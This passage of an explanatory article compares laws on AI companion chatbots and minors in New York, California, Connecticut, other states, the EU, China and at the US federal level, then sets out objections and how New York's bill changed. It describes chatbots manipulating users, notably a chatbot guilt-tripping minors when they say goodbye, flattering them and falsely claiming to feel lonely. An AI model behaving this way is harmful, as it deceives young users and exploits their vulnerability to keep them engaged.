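California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, one of several bills on children and technology (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said the law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires safety assessments, testing, independent audits and stronger parental controls (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Brinsa notes that companies generally have to take "reasonable measures"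 against harmful behaviour, which lets them cite their process if something goes wrong.

Many other states use the same standard. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written for the law firm DLA Piper, compares the companion bot laws that states had passed before Hochul signed S9051B. Ten of the twelve add duties towards minors. These generally include reasonable measures against manipulative ways of prolonging use, such as points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a user from seeking an adult's help. Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027.

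Connecticut instead bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a strict reading of "capable" would keep every such chatbot from minors. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar test, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a total ban. The reach of Connecticut's law will depend largely on how likely a harmful reply must be to count as reasonably foreseeable. A company couldn't safely rely on not having tested its chatbot, because the standard is what it could reasonably have foreseen.

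### Europe, China and Washington

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025, for users of every age. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

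These bans are closer than New York's to the philosophical definitions of manipulation because they depend on how an influence affects a decision. They are also much harder to apply to a single message. A guilt appeal that keeps a teenager typing for another 26 seconds has changed her behaviour but hardly caused significant harm. Months of such appeals that cut her off from her friends might qualify, but a regulator would have the same difficulty proving that the appeals caused the harm as families who sue.

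The four approaches would treat the same chatbot quite differently. In the table's example, a company has tested its chatbot carefully and fixed the faults it found, but the chatbot still responds to one in 1,000 goodbyes from minors by trying to make them feel guilty for leaving.

| Legal test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| New York's list of barred features | A violation, perhaps for every such reply |
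| Reasonable measures | Probably no violation, because the company tested and made corrections |
| Connecticut's foreseeable capability | Possibly a violation, if the reply is among the listed harms, since the tests made it foreseeable |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | No violation without significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |

China's internet regulator proposed rules on humanlike AI in December 2025 that dealt with dependence more directly. The draft would bar providers from designing services to addict users or replace social contact. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene, which would require closer monitoring of private conversations than New York's law does.

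In the United States, Congress has left most regulation of AI chatbots to the states. The GUARD Act, a bill that two senators introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The commission did not accuse them of wrongdoing. President Donald Trump has warned states against regulating AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also proposed national legislation that would override state rules but exempt child safety laws. It did not exempt those laws from the lawsuits.

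### The objections

Gluck mainly criticises New York's law for being vague. She told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify some of this with rules and examples, but companies have only nine weeks between the signing and the start date. Supporters can reply that courts have applied "deceptive", another broad word, to advertising for decades. That argument is stronger for a chatbot's claims to have emotions than for flattery or opinions, which courts have had less reason to define.

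Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language in New York's measure raises free speech concerns, according to Brinsa. The strongest precedent for that argument is a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The court wanted proof that the games caused harm and did not accept studies that showed only a correlation. If judges treat chatbots' replies as protected speech, New York could face a similar demand for proof, but most of the experiments it could cite tested adults.

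The state could answer that it is regulating a product. A company whose chatbot tells a child that it feels lonely is making a false claim about what it sells, and the First Amendment gives misleading commercial claims little protection. The judge in the Garcia case also declined to dismiss that suit on free speech grounds. The state's argument is persuasive for claims of feeling. It is weaker for opinions, because "the second verse is stronger" doesn't become deceptive when a chatbot puts "I think" in front of it. If a court struck down the rule on opinions, the other rules could survive because the law provides for that.

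Age checks affect everyone who wants the full version. The law requires companies to delete the information straight after a check and forbids them to use it for anything else unless another law requires it. This protects users only if companies and their contractors comply. In October 2025, Discord, a messaging platform, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it had collected for age-related appeals. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites that year, but those sites carry material that minors have no right to see. The justification for making adults identify themselves is less obvious when a chatbot helps with chemistry.

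Tech:NYC also warns that companies might restrict minors' access to tutoring, homework and coding tools. The law doesn't require this, because a chatbot can explain an equation without claiming friendship. But a company that can't tell which sentences are illegal may find it cheaper to block minors than to rewrite its chatbot. Minors would then lose help with learning as well as the flattery.

Companies also complain about having to follow a different law in each state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Many of the differences are only inconvenient, since a chatbot that gives a break reminder every two hours also satisfies a three-hour rule. But some laws could conflict. Tobey and colleagues describe laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon that require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of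 crisis. Recognizing repeated signs may require using what someone wrote last week, which New York could forbid if the user is a minor. A company can run different versions in different states, but a teenager's protection would then change when she crossed the state line.

### How the New York bill changed

Business groups lobbied against the bill. In May 2026, The Business Council objected to private lawsuits with punitive damages and to strict liability for conduct that deceives nobody. It argued that the bill would discourage useful innovation and that legislators should let the 2025 companion law work first.

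The first version, from January, was the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026). It would have let anyone injured by a violation sue. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. They also dropped a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me", and added the exemption for efficiency, research and technical assistance.

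Other changes made the bill stricter for companies. The January version banned flattery only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety, but the final law bans all flattery. Legislators also narrowed the customer service exemption to chatbots that can't discuss anything else, and stopped companies from accepting a user's word that she is an adult. The two texts don't show who asked for each change, although the end of private lawsuits matches what The Business Council wanted.

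The narrowness of the exemptions matters more than their number. Nearly every general-purpose chatbot can help with homework, so a general exemption for educational tools could cover most of the products that teenagers use. The requirement that an exempt chatbot be unable to discuss other topics prevents this. It also denies the exemption to a tutor that can notice a student is upset and suggest a break.

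### Enforcement so far

Regulators have mostly used older laws. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI and the suits that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 rely largely on consumer protection statutes. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to check users' ages. The authority was applying privacy law, so it didn't examine whether Replika's messages were manipulative.

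New York's attorney general can't sue over the newly barred features until January. Her office must run a website for complaints, and people will probably submit screenshots of everything from threats of suicide to compliments on homework. Cases about self-harm and sexual material will be the easiest to win because the law's wording is clearest there. A court may not decide for years whether a chatbot can tell a 14-year-old that it is sorry she had a bad day.
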